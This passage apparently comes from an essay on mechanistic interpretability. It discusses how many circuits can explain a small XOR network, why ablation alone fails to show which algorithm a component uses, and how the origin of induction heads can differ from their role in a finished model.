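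A more basic problem is that a network may not contain one identifiable mechanism for the function to explain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each of these could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which makes about 45,500 interpretations in all.

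The researchers also worked in the opposite order, first choosing an algorithm and then searching for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when their values were changed. They found perfect matches for both algorithms they tried, in 159 different versions. The problem got worse as networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

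Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different, because the networks and tasks they studied were tiny. But induction circuits are already somewhat ambiguous. In the image-and-label models, the strongest induction head could do the task almost perfectly alone, and so could the other seven together, so it was unclear which to call the circuit. Both seemed to use the same algorithm, which makes this a milder problem than having hundreds of incompatible algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. The explanation of induction heads does fairly well by that standard, because it predicts which changes to the training loss will prevent them from forming.

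Ablation alone doesn't show which algorithm a circuit uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. They give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Silencing it disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to it causes only temporary problems. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so it exaggerates what the silenced region does. In language models, ablation understates what a head does when later components compensate for its loss.

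Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation a part is supposed to perform and testing predictions that would fail if it did something else. For an induction head, one such test would be to replace the record of the previous token at one position with the record of another. If the head uses that record to find its match, its attention should shift accordingly, and so should the token it copies. Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same across models, seeds and training stages, and they cite evidence that algorithms are often more stable than the components that carry them out. The function of copying may therefore be a better explanation of why the same algorithm recurs across models than of which heads run it.

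Biderman and colleagues make the related complaint that most research on the mechanisms of neural networks neglects the ultimate cause of the structures it finds. They consider induction heads one of the few successes, because researchers have followed them through training and across different settings. They contrast induction heads with selective neurons, which respond to one class of output, such as pictures of a single kind of object. Selective neurons once seemed a promising way to understand what networks compute, but later work found that they are left over from early training and harm the finished network's performance.

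Selective neurons show that a structure's present effects can differ from its past ones. An induction head could likewise form because it copied and later do little copying, as may have happened to the heads in Pythia that turned into function-vector heads. Copying would still be the selected effect that explains the head's origin, but the head would have a different causal role in the finished model. To find such heads, researchers would have to ablate the same heads at many points in training and measure when their contribution to copying rises and falls.
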